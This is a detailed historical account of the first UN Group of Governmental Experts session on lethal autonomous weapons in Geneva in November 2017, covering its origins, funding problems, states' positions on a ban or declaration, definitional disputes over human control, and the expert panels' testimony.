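# The first UN expert-group session on lethal autonomous weapons, Geneva, 13–17 November 2017

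## How the session came about and how it was organised

From 13 to 17 November 2017, diplomats from 86 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva for the first formal session on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator's direct involvement. They met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the group. The diplomats agreed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to such weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. They also recommended ten more days of talks in 2018, but did not open treaty negotiations.

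### A treaty built from protocols

The CCW, which dates from 1980, bans or restricts weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. It does so through protocols, separate agreements that each cover one kind of weapon. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, a design that Gill (2020) calls modular in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*. By 2017 there were five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosives that wars leave behind. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Davis and Verbruggen counted 125 states parties, known in the treaty as High Contracting Parties,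 at the end of 2017.

The parties take decisions by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. They include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which gives any new protocol unusual weight. Davis and Verbruggen attribute the recent deadlock in many CCW discussions partly to states exploiting the consensus rule and partly to disagreement over what military need requires.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons took encouragement from the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a ban since 2012, cited the lasers in its briefing for the session, *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017), as a weapon that states outlawed before anyone had acquired or used it. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the CCW parties welcomed the fact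 that there was still no confirmed use of the lasers. Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that during the session Egypt pointed out that states had banned the lasers without first defining them, and Algeria pointed out that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry.

The ban on blinding lasers shows that CCW states can act early, but it is less help in deciding exactly what a ban on autonomy would cover. A blinding laser has one recognisable purpose, whereas software can give autonomy to many different weapons. Gill later wrote that digital tools, unlike tanks or ballistic missiles, do not count as weapons independently of their context.

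### From informal talks to a formal group

The subject reached the CCW through the UN's human rights system. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on the ethical and legal problems of "lethal autonomous robots", and the UN Human Rights Council discussed the matter in May. That November the CCW parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

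Three informal meetings followed, each about a week long. France chaired the first in 2014, and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two in 2015 and 2016. About 80 countries attended, according to a statement Human Rights Watch (2017) gave for the Campaign. Few governments stated their position on acquiring fully autonomous weapons. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, only Israel and the United States explicitly said they were keeping that option open, while Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire them.

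These meetings had little power to decide anything, and each ended in a report that the chair issued on their own responsibility. In November 2015 the parties added a clause to the mandate for the next meeting, under which the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work". *Bombing, burning and killer robots*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, identified this clause as the only new element in the mandate. The clause mattered because the experts used it in April 2016 to recommend a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

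At a preparatory meeting in September 2016, the United States called a formal group premature and Russia urged caution, noting that LAWS had no standard definition, as Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* recorded. By December the United States supported the group, as did France and the United Kingdom, though all three wanted modest results such as shared good practice. Russia still opposed the group openly but did not block it, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*. On 16 December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold every five years to review the convention, agreed to establish the group. Human Rights Watch welcomed the decision as an incremental step. Reaching Critical Will was less positive, writing in *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016) that on every issue before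 the conference the states had taken "the most minimal steps possible".

The decision created an "open-ended" group, meaning that any party could join. By contrast, the UN's groups of governmental experts on cyber security have only fifteen to twenty-five members, as Gill notes. The new group would meet for ten days in 2017, in two sessions, and report to the parties' annual meeting in November. It was asked to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", but not to draft a treaty. The quoted phrase is from the mandate, as cited in *Autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

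The list of topics was long. At its head stood the characteristics of LAWS and a working definition, together with the application of international law. That meant above all international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. Davis and Verbruggen give the remainder:

- human rights law
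- legal and political responsibility
- ethical and moral questions
- regional and global stability
- the threshold for armed conflict
- the risk of an arms race
- proliferation, including to armed groups outside state control
- related cyber risks

There was no generally agreed definition of LAWS in 2017. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets, which it called the "critical functions", without human intervention. Its adviser Neil Davison explained this definition in UNODA (2017), a collection of essays from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The definition was deliberately broad and covered some weapons already in service, including missile defences, certain loitering munitions and some sentry guns. Davison did not intend it to settle which systems were unlawful. Much of the debate instead concerned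 "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep enough control over a weapon's use of force. How much control was enough, and over which functions, remained in dispute.

### Ten days cut to five

The Review Conference had offered two dates for the opening session, 24–28 April or 21–25 August 2017, and made the earlier one conditional on funding being available by 1 March. The April session did not take place, and on 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who presided over the CCW that year, announced that the August session would not either. Other CCW activities were also cancelled, and Schmitt (2017) reported in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* that even the November session depended on sufficient funds.

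Several states owed money, but Brazil, which had last paid its CCW dues in 2010, owed far more than the others. In *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited a UN summary that put Brazil's share at 86 per cent of the arrears across four humanitarian disarmament treaties, including the CCW. The Campaign's November briefing put Brazil's share of the CCW arrears alone at 70 per cent. Brazil paid about two months before the session, which reduced the CCW's deficit to $56,000.

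The cancellation resulted from both arrears and a change in UN accounting practices. Brazil had been in default throughout the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016, but those had gone ahead. Under the new practices, which the parties acknowledged in the United Nations document of December 2016, funds had to be available 90 days before any meeting, so long-standing debts now prevented CCW meetings from taking place. The Campaign wrote that "ostensibly" financial obstacles had set the process back, which hinted at another kind of reluctance, but its briefing offered no evidence that any state had withheld money in order to stall. Brazil, the largest debtor, is unlikely to have done so, since it called for a ban at the November session.

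A week after the session, the parties adopted measures to prevent a repeat, including two-year budget estimates and largely paperless meetings, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). They also confirmed that each party must contribute to every meeting that the secretariat expects it to attend.

On 21 August, the day the cancelled session would have opened, 116 company founders and specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence, including Elon Musk, published an open letter to the CCW parties. They warned that autonomous weapons threatened to become "the third revolution in warfare" (quoted in Lawfare, a publication on national security law) and would let armed conflict move "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They urged the parties to "double their efforts" in November. Human Rights Watch (2017), speaking for the Campaign at an informal event that Germany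 held later that month, noted that many of the signatories had also signed a call for a ban in 2015. It presented the new letter as support for that call, citing the concerns the letter raised and its demand for preventive action. The plea it quoted from the new letter was less specific than a call for a ban, asking governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

### Gill's method

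Gill had five days for a programme meant for ten. His mandate listed a working definition of LAWS near the top, but he chose not to start there. Davis and Verbruggen explain that earlier talks had foundered on attempts to define LAWS, and that he wanted the group to build a shared understanding of the underlying issues instead. In a three-page "food-for-thought" paper dated 4 September 2017, he put broad questions to governments about technology, military effects, and law and ethics. Biontino had circulated a similar paper before the 2015 meeting.

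Gill gave his reasons in the introduction to the UNODA essays. He wanted the group first to establish the "ground truth on technology and its military applications" and agree on what its main terms meant. It would turn to policy options only "in the next stage". He also wanted the group to catch up with developments in the technology, remarking that 18 months is a long time in technology development.

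There is a good case for postponing the definition. A definition determines what any later prohibition would cover, so states that disagree about a prohibition will have the same disagreement over the definition, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block agreement. The drawback was that postponement let Britain keep arguing that it was too early to ban weapons nobody had yet defined.

Before the session opened, the Campaign complained that the programme covered artificial intelligence and society at large too broadly, gave too little time to proliferation and human control, and left out human rights. It regretted that Gill had postponed the definition until 2018. It said that, after four years of briefings by outside specialists, governments should send their own experts to say what they would and would not accept. The choice of speakers also drew criticism. Five of the 25 invited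 panellists (20 per cent) were women, compared with 42 per cent at the 2016 meeting.

### The week in Geneva

Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the account of the Campaign's coordinator, describes how the five days ran.

| Day | Proceedings |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 November | Morning: opening and general statements. Afternoon: expert panel on technology. |
| Tuesday 14 November | Morning: panel on military effects. Afternoon: panel on law and ethics. |
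| Wednesday 15 November | Morning: remaining general statements. Afternoon: discussion of Gill's food-for-thought paper. |
| Thursday 16 November | Debate on the way ahead, after which Gill presented a draft report. |
| Friday 17 November | Morning: panel on cross-cutting questions. Afternoon: revised draft, which states adopted by consensus at about 7 pm. |

Forty-nine countries spoke individually in the general debate, and Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 states. Sixteen delegations responded to Gill's paper on Wednesday afternoon. Thirty-five countries, the Non-Aligned Movement and the ICRC spoke in the debate on the way ahead.

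The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had expected a little over 70 states to attend. Both Wareham and Teicher (2025), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, count 86, although the Campaign's review of the year, *2017*, gives 91. UN bodies, the ICRC, about three dozen campaigners and several academics also took part. Campaigners could attend, make statements, hand out documents and hold side events, but only states could submit working papers.

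There were nine papers besides Gill's own, and Russia and the United States contributed for the first time. The titles in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* indicate how far apart governments were on where to begin. Belgium wrote about the definition of LAWS and the United States about their characteristics. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote about weapons reviews, the legal checks on new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties under Article 36. France and Germany favoured a political declaration, a joint statement of commitments without legal force. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a legally binding treaty or CCW protocol, which could ban the weapons, regulate them or do both.

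The UN did not broadcast the proceedings. Delegations' prepared statements went online, but the most detailed published accounts of the exchanges between delegations are by Wareham and Acheson, who both worked for organisations campaigning for a ban.

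## What the states wanted and where they disagreed

Every state in the debate accepted that people must keep some control over weapons, but they disagreed about what to do next. Twenty-two states wanted a ban. France and Germany led a group that preferred a political declaration. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel wanted no new instrument for the time being. China sounded supportive of a ban but sided with the ban's opponents on most practical questions.

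### A binding instrument

Nineteen states had called for a ban before the session, starting with Pakistan in May 2013. Brazil and Iraq joined them on the Monday and Uganda on the Thursday, bringing the total to 22 by Wareham's count. Thirteen were Latin American, only the Holy See was European, and none was a permanent member of the Security Council. European governments were more cautious than the European Parliament, which had called in 2014 for a ban on developing, producing and using weapons that can strike without human intervention, as PAX's *Keeping Control* (2017) recounts.

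Cuba based its case on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a grave danger before they have full proof of it. *Confronting reality* (Acheson 2017) reports Pakistan's argument that wars without human intervention would be more inhumane, that states would resort to force more readily, and that targeted killings and clandestine operations would increase. Pakistan also warned the states developing such weapons that they could not expect to keep them to themselves, and that an arms race might end with armed groups acquiring them. Panama argued that once the weapons existed, powerful interests would form around them and make them harder to control.

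Chile responded to the common objection that the technology had civilian uses by saying that almost all military technology does. It also argued that states which said LAWS did not exist, another common objection, should not mind a prohibition. This second argument works well against Britain, which told the session that it would never develop lethal systems that could be used without human control, and so would apparently give up nothing by promising the same in a treaty. The argument has less force against a government that wants to remain free to develop such weapons, or one that fears a loosely worded treaty would cover weapons it already has.

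Several states wanted a moratorium while a treaty was under discussion. Egypt and Pakistan raised the idea early in the week, and Chile asked that the group's report recommend that all CCW parties commit to one. On Thursday, the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), Nicaragua, Panama and Peru also supported a moratorium. It would have addressed Panama's worry about vested interests, although states would still have had to agree which weapons it covered.

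The NAM's position was new, but it was not a clear call for a ban. On the Monday, the movement backed a legally binding instrument without specifically calling for a ban. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) reports that on the Thursday it said the 2018 sessions should work out the elements of an instrument to "ban or restrict" LAWS. Brazil also spoke of "prohibitions and regulations", and Cuba wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons but only regulate semi-autonomous ones. Davis and Verbruggen describe the NAM's proposal as an instrument to regulate LAWS and list it separately from the call for a ban.

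The movement's hundred or so members therefore should not be counted among the states that wanted a ban. Cuba and Brazil both claimed that a clear majority wanted some kind of binding instrument, and that claim is based on including the movement's members. But some members may have supported the group's statement less strongly than others. India, which belongs to the movement, warned the session against rushing into regulations before the technology was fully understood.

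### The French-German plan

France and Germany considered a prohibition premature but wanted more than discussion. Their working paper proposed a political declaration, followed by a code of conduct that would bind states politically but not legally. It also proposed a body of technical experts within the CCW to follow developments in the technology, an idea that still appeared four years later in a paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2021).

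Switzerland made the fullest case for the declaration, calling it a practical and achievable next step that could give the talks momentum. The text could describe the characteristics of autonomous weapons, commit states to a certain level of human control and set out the relevant law. This was a serious argument because the CCW decides by consensus, and a treaty that the major military powers opposed had no prospect of adoption there.

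The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland gave the plan preliminary support on the first day. By Thursday, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Poland had supported a declaration, though supporters differed over its purpose and content. Spain wanted a later code of conduct to include a register of transparency measures. Japan called the French-German paper "persuasive and valuable", but Acheson lists both Japan and Latvia among the states that did not yet want tangible outcomes.

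Germany's motives were partly diplomatic. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* explains that Berlin wanted a common position with France, which would not support a full ban, and that it settled on a declaration as a first step to try to please everyone.

The ban states were divided over the plan. Argentina, Brazil and Chile could accept a declaration as an interim step, each on its own terms:

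- Argentina wanted the declaration to be the starting point for a binding instrument.
- Brazil wanted it to help produce a definition and a commitment to the application of IHL.
- Chile wanted it to contain a commitment to a moratorium.

Pakistan said that voluntary measures could only be an interim step. Algeria, by contrast, could not envisage voluntary measures without a treaty, and Panama thought a declaration or code would leave gaps. Cuba and Brazil distrusted the idea of an expert body that, unlike the existing group, would not be open to every party.

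On the other side of the debate, the United States, Russia and China also declined to support a declaration, so the compromise had no better chance of consensus that week than the treaty it was meant to replace.

### No new instrument yet

The United States offered the most developed case against new rules. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), one of its two working papers, argued that autonomy can help armed forces apply the law of war. Some munitions already deactivate or destroy themselves once they have served their purpose, which reduces the danger to civilians. Better guidance makes bombs and missiles less likely to hit the wrong target. Defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells give a commander time to think before firing back at the source of the attack, which has usually been done immediately. A smart grenade launcher that can hit fighters behind cover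 may remove the need to shell a neighbourhood with artillery.

Only some of these examples bear on the dispute. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover a mine that switches itself off or a bomb that steers towards a target a person has picked, because neither chooses its target. The defensive systems do choose their targets, and they are good evidence that autonomy can protect people. But they fire at projectiles, and the hardest cases concern software that must distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

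The United States also reasoned that attitudes to a technology often change with experience, so hasty judgements might block useful innovation. It considered a ban premature and supported neither a treaty nor a declaration.

Israel agreed with the United States about the benefits, citing less collateral damage and less danger to friendly forces. It also argued that states should proceed carefully and incrementally because of the weapons' "futuristic nature" and the differences of opinion about them.

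In its working paper, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), Russia called the lack of "working samples" the main problem in the discussion. It argued that states could not justify preventive bans on such a broad and poorly understood class of weapons. It added that civilian and military systems use the same technology, so restrictions might deprive civilians of the benefits of autonomy. During the session, Russia suggested recording points of emerging consensus gradually, in "little steps". By Thursday, it opposed any concrete output, even an interim one.

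Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One that this position seemed at odds with the claims of Russian defence companies, which seemed to be racing to build the weapons Moscow said did not exist. Sam Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses thought Russians were genuinely unsure how such systems would work in battle. Both may be right, since a government unsure what a technology will do has a reason to stay free to develop and test it.

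Britain wanted a definition before any ban, while Israel held that it was too early to define the weapons. Acheson pointed out that the two positions together make a catch-22 in a body that needs consensus. Britain, Israel, the United States, Finland and Sweden saw national weapons reviews as the best safeguard in the meantime, and the expert panels examined whether such reviews were enough.

### China's position

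China gave the most alarming forecast of any government that week. It predicted that "unmanned war" would become the norm, with "fearless" machines fighting one another and people. It said wars would break out more often because they would kill fewer people and cost less money, and so arouse less opposition at home. It urged the group to seek "fundamental solutions" rather than "interim placebos", and said that weapons that cannot comply with IHL should be prohibited.

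Acheson's report on the Wednesday lists China among the states that reiterated support for a legally binding ban. Wareham's list of ban states, compiled three months later, leaves China out, and her narrative places it among the states opposed to any action at that stage. The two accounts draw on different parts of China's position. China's call for fundamental solutions and its conditional statement that unlawful weapons should be prohibited can be read as support for a ban. On the Thursday, however, China rejected a declaration and a code of conduct and joined the states that did not want concrete outcomes yet. It complained that some delegates were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys, and it wanted future work to concentrate on a working definition.

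The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti to its list in April 2018, bringing the total to 26. It added China after the country said for the first time that it wished to negotiate a CCW protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. When the Campaign asked, China confirmed that its call covered only use.

A ban on use alone would leave a large exception, because a state could still develop, produce and stockpile the weapons, and be ready to deploy them if the agreement broke down. Pakistan and most campaigners wanted to prevent the arms race itself, which such a ban would not do. China also insisted on staying within the CCW, arguing that a treaty made elsewhere without the "major players" would be "meaningless". This is a reasonable point about effectiveness, but staying within the CCW also preserved China's veto.

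### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Although Gill had put off defining the weapons, delegations kept returning to the definition in their statements. One participant told Defense One that many states had come prepared to discuss definitions. According to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, differing views of autonomy took up most of the time, but the group never negotiated a text.

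A warship's automatic missile defence shows what was at stake. The crew sets the speeds and headings that identify an incoming missile, then switches the system on. The radar then finds matching objects, the computer selects one, and the gun fires without a sailor's approval, because approving each shot would take too long. A sailor watches the system and can switch it off.

| Source of the wording | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the ship's defence covered? |
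|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| US Defense Department | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even if a person can override it | Yes |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and engages targets with lethal force, without human intervention | Probably, though it fires at missiles and not at people |
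| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack once launched | Probably not, because the sailor can switch it off |
| France | It has no human supervision once activated | No, because the sailor supervises it |
| Belgium | It is free of human supervision in identifying targets, in its lethal intent and in programming itself | No, because it cannot reprogram itself |
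| United Kingdom | It understands higher-level intent and decides on a course of action without depending on human oversight | No, because it follows fixed rules |

France, Germany, Italy and Russia wanted the definition to cover only future systems. France would therefore have excluded an existing system even if it met the French test of having no supervision. Spain specifically asked to leave out the automated defences of ships and aircraft. Brazil refused to accept any definition that gave existing technology a "blanket waiver", and Egypt also wanted existing systems considered. New Zealand wanted the group to study current systems to learn what might be unacceptable, even if later rules did not cover them.

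The British definition is the most demanding, since it requires a machine to understand a commander's purpose. DIIS objected that such a definition limits the debate to future weapons and leaves out those already in use or close to it. The definition also means that Britain gives up little by promising never to build such weapons.

Interests explain some of these choices, as DIIS suggests, but not the American one. The United States used one of the broadest definitions and still opposed a ban. The Defense Department had written that definition for its own internal policy. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that a legal definition serves to set the scope of a particular rule, and that the group, which was not negotiating a rule, needed only a general understanding of the weapons' characteristics. The paper also rejected tests based on how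 intelligent the machine is. It reasoned that the law governs how people use a rocket, regardless of whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. That argument counts against the British definition as much as against any proposed by the states seeking a ban.

Russia objected most sharply to the Red Cross's focus on critical functions. It said that machines already handled targeting better than people did, and that a definition built on that function would imply handing the task back to humans. The Red Cross did not mean its wording to settle which weapons were unlawful, so Russia's fear was more plausible as a prediction of what states seeking a ban would do with that wording once the group had adopted it.

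### Which decisions people must control

States disagreed about where in an attack a person has to decide. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* divides the process into three steps: a person or machine defines the kind of target, selects a particular one and engages it. For a naval mine, programmers define the target by its acoustic signature, and the mine selects and engages it by itself.

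The Netherlands argued that autonomous weapons raise no additional ethical issues, and need no ban, as long as they remain under meaningful human control "on the wider loop". It would not allow weapons without such control. Welsh (2019) explains that the wider loop includes defining target classes as well as selecting and engaging targets. Commanders would exercise control by deciding what the weapon may attack and whether to deploy it. The Dutch expected such weapons to work alongside soldiers.

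Brazil replied that the wider loop helps establish who is responsible for an attack, but not which weapons can comply with IHL. It said compliance requires people to have control in the "inner loop". Cuba similarly demanded that humans control the selection of targets.

The Dutch approach allows the ship's missile defence, because officers set its criteria and switched it on. It might also allow a weapon that spends hours over a city looking for people who match a profile, although circumstances could change long after anyone approved the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the Dutch approach as too permissive because it places control at the planning stage. Brazil's approach would rule out the weapon over the city, but if it required a person to approve every target, it would also rule out the ship's defence, which works only without that approval.

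The United States avoided the word "control" and spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It preferred this phrase because it emphasizes human beings, to whom the law applies. Designers would have to let commanders and operators exercise this judgment, but the appropriate level would vary, and the United States accepted no minimum level of control for every weapon. This flexibility allows for settings as different as a ship at sea and a city street, but it makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether a weapon meets the standard.

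Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, found many parallels between the rival terms and thought most of the disputes were marginal. That is fair about the vocabulary, but the Netherlands and Brazil disagreed about more than wording, since their disagreement determined whether a weapon that picks its own targets could ever be acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini blame the search for a single formula to fit all weapons and all their uses. On the Thursday, Switzerland had made the more practical suggestion that the group work out what type of control is needed, when and where.

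## What the expert panels said on the disputed questions

Gill gave four of the week's sessions to panels of six invited experts. The computer scientists told delegates that engineers could already build crude autonomous weapons, but not ones that would reliably comply with the law. The officers, lawyers and ethicists who followed disagreed about whether that called for new rules. Acheson's daily reports give the fullest account of the exchanges. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, also relays the UN's summary of each panel.

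### Technology: what engineers could build in 2017

Gary Marcus of New York University said that the AI of 2017 could tell objects apart when given a great deal of data, but had no common sense and could not deal with unusual situations. Each successful system had learned only one task. He warned that a machine that does not understand the world may be more frightening than one that does.

Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, explained why testing would not easily remove the faults. Programmers can run ordinary software through a series of tests and correct what fails, but an AI system learns its behaviour. Shroff used self-driving cars as his example and said a weapon's mistakes would be much worse. Harmony Mothibe of the South African firm BotsZA described similar difficulties with data and with interpreting language in civilian work such as agriculture.

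Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex predicted that there would still be no ethical robots in 50 years. Her point was partly about engineering, but she also said that robots "are not moral beings", so responsibility for what they do always lies with a person or an institution. Her prediction therefore does not settle whether a weapon could reliably comply with IHL.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, whose short film *Slaughterbots* campaigners showed at a side event, separated technical feasibility from legality, which delegates tended to conflate. He was sure that engineers could build LAWS but doubted that the weapons could comply with the law. He also had moral objections that compliance would not have resolved. He wanted states to treat LAWS as weapons of mass destruction because they would be cheap, indiscriminate and easy to spread. That description fits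 small drones released in large numbers, but not a warship's missile defence, which is just as autonomous under the Red Cross definition.

Russia argued that the deployment of LAWS was too far away. The panellists disagreed. They said that a weapon that could comply with IHL or human rights law was far away, but that a crude weapon that attacked one category of people, with no understanding of how those people related to one another, was ready now. Brazil had raised the problem of bias in setting targets, and several panellists called it significant. The next day Brazil concluded from the panel that automated killing would advance while the ability to kill lawfully and ethically would not, and that this imbalance made the weapons suitable for prohibition.

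Others at the session agreed with the panellists on feasibility. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) said that autonomous weapons were already possible for simple missions. He illustrated how fast the technology was changing with two programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained AlphaGo on 30 million human moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat AlphaGo 100 games to none after three days of playing itself. Because the technology changes so fast, he advised states to ask which decisions they would want people to make even if they had every machine they could imagine.

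Noel Sharkey, who spoke for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered delegates who thought nobody was developing lethal autonomous weapons. ICRAC (2017) pointed to company announcements of fully autonomous fighter jets, tanks and submarines, and to a combat module from the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov that would use neural networks to identify targets. Sharkey admitted that he could not verify the companies' claims. An arms maker's advertising is reasonable evidence that somebody is trying to build a weapon, though it is weak evidence that the weapon works.

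According to the UN summary, as Evans relays it, general AI was not as close as many believed, and "dumb machines" and failures between people and machines posed more risk than machines that could outthink humans. A government could take the distance of general AI as a reason to wait, but the danger the panel described did not depend on any further breakthrough, which counts against waiting.

Accounts differ on what DeepMind's speaker, Sean Legassick, endorsed. Wareham writes that he affirmed the company's institutional support for a ban. Acheson, whose report appeared the next day, records only a requirement of human control. In her account, Legassick argued that the necessary degree of control depends on the surroundings, the chance of unforeseen events and the possible harm. He said all three make human control necessary in war, so nobody should deploy a weapon without it. Wareham wrote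 three months later and drew partly on Acheson's notes, but also on notes by a Human Rights Watch colleague and two Harvard students, who may have heard something Acheson left out. Wareham may also have treated the requirement as equivalent to a ban, since the Campaign wanted to prohibit weapons that lack such control.

### Verifying a ban without harming civilian AI

Sweden asked whether anyone could verify a ban. Russell and Marcus thought so, citing as a model the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the chemical industry cooperates with inspectors. But they expected misuse to be harder to verify or attribute once the weapons were in use, because someone could override the algorithms and change the mission.

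The comparison with chemical weapons gives more reason to expect industry to cooperate than to expect violations to be detected. Inspectors can test for a forbidden substance, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software. Australia had warned that same day that the materials for cheap autonomous weapons would not be traceable. On Tuesday, Russia asked how a CCW protocol could control AI development in private companies or a "grey market" in the technology. Patrick Bezombes, a French brigadier on the military panel, replied that regulation would need a technical standard to guarantee the quality of algorithms. Such a standard would help honest manufacturers but do little about illicit trade.

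Cuba asked whether a ban would interfere with peaceful uses of AI, and the panellists seemed to agree that it would not. Russell observed that Britain's ban on automatic weapons does not stop anyone from using metal. Sharkey said that campaigners wanted to prohibit autonomy only in selecting targets and applying force, and did not object to it in other military functions. Sharkey's distinction is a good answer to the fear that a ban's wording would cover civilian products. Verification is harder to separate from civilian AI, because inspectors who rely on industry would need some access to the companies that make it.

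### Military effects: would commanders want them?

Bezombes divided automated systems into four levels by decreasing human command: teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous. Many countries were already developing and deploying systems at the first three levels, so he advised the group to consider only future technology such as fully autonomous weapons. He described these as outside the military hierarchy, beyond control and impossible to deactivate. An army would have little use for such weapons, and a group that studied only these would have avoided most of the practical dispute.

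Acheson (2017) reports in *Losing control* that Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to leaving out existing technology. Switzerland argued that existing technology would help to show how autonomous systems could comply with IHL. Brazil and Ireland also objected to the word "lethal", because the law protects civilian buildings as well as lives.

Japan asked whether a commander would ever be reluctant to use LAWS. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British Ministry of Defence said it depended on what people trusted the systems to do. He argued that soldiers never want unpredictable equipment, partly for moral reasons and partly because reliability has tactical value. He thought that leaving warfare entirely to machines would be morally wrong and was unlikely ever to be technologically possible. A robot sent into a city in 2017 would struggle to open a door, let alone tell a child from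 a combatant.

Brown's argument gives armies a good reason to reject erratic weapons, but it does less to protect civilians, because a weapon can be predictable and still unlawful, such as one that fires at every vehicle in an area. Predictability is also hard to establish. David Shim of KAIST, a South Korean research university, explained that an automated process has a known outcome, while an autonomous machine follows rules in circumstances so complex that its behaviour is hard to foresee. In his scheme, an intelligent machine can write its own rules. When Sweden asked how to test such systems, Shim proposed trying every imaginable scenario instead of a sample. That would still leave out the scenarios nobody had imagined, the kind Marcus had said AI handled badly.

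Lydia Kostopoulos of the US National Defense University agreed that trust requires a technology to perform exactly as expected, but thought that commanders who had grown up with AI might accept things on the battlefield that their elders would not. Sierra Leone noted that experts at earlier CCW meetings had said no commander would delegate authority to autonomous weapons, while delegates were now hearing about cost savings and military advantages. It asked in which situations a commander would delegate.

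### Would they spare civilians?

Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy at West Point argued on humanitarian grounds that autonomous weapons could reduce "collateral damage". Egypt asked whether bias in the programming might instead kill more civilians. A representative of the University of Birmingham pointed to the civilian casualties that armed drones already cause. Sierra Leone recalled the previous day's evidence that machines lack common sense, and added that even the most trusted systems malfunction. It asked why, then, there would be no collateral damage, and who would be responsible for it.

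Korpela replied that civilians die mainly because soldiers do not know enough about their surroundings, and that better information reduces the risk. In a city, an autonomous weapon might attack a single combatant directly, decide faster or use non-lethal force. He did not address malfunctions.

His examples are plausible for a weapon that works as intended, but not all of them require autonomy. Better information would help a person making the decision just as much, and a remotely operated weapon can also attack one combatant or use non-lethal force. Of the benefits, faster decisions depend most on removing the human, and they also leave the least time to correct an error. *These are the droids we're looking for* (Acheson 2017) traces the humanitarian claims to countries that have their own development programmes and, in some cases, already kill civilians with semi-autonomous drones. This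 is a reason to examine the claims closely, but it does not prove them false.

### Law and ethics: is existing law enough?

France considered IHL sufficient and asked why states would need to codify ethical rules beyond it. Russia said the problem with IHL was poor compliance by actors who ignored the rules or lacked the national mechanisms to apply them. It also asked why critics singled out LAWS when unpredictability and loss of control could affect other advanced weapons too.

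Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of Russia's Diplomatic Academy agreed that there was enough law. But he did not attribute every breach to negligence, and he wanted the rules explained better to commanders, legal advisers and military prosecutors. He opposed a binding instrument while there was no definition, because states might end up applying a text that recorded only an agreement to disagree. He preferred non-binding guidelines, which states could develop as they learned more, and suggested looking at export controls. When the discussion turned to the blinding laser protocol as a model, he said that, according to anecdotal reports, those lasers had already existed in some form.

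Marie-Hélène Parizeau, who spoke for UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, disagreed that the law was enough, saying that ethics requires an evaluation that goes beyond legal rules. Her commission held that giving a machine the moral responsibility for taking a life violates human dignity and devalues all human life.

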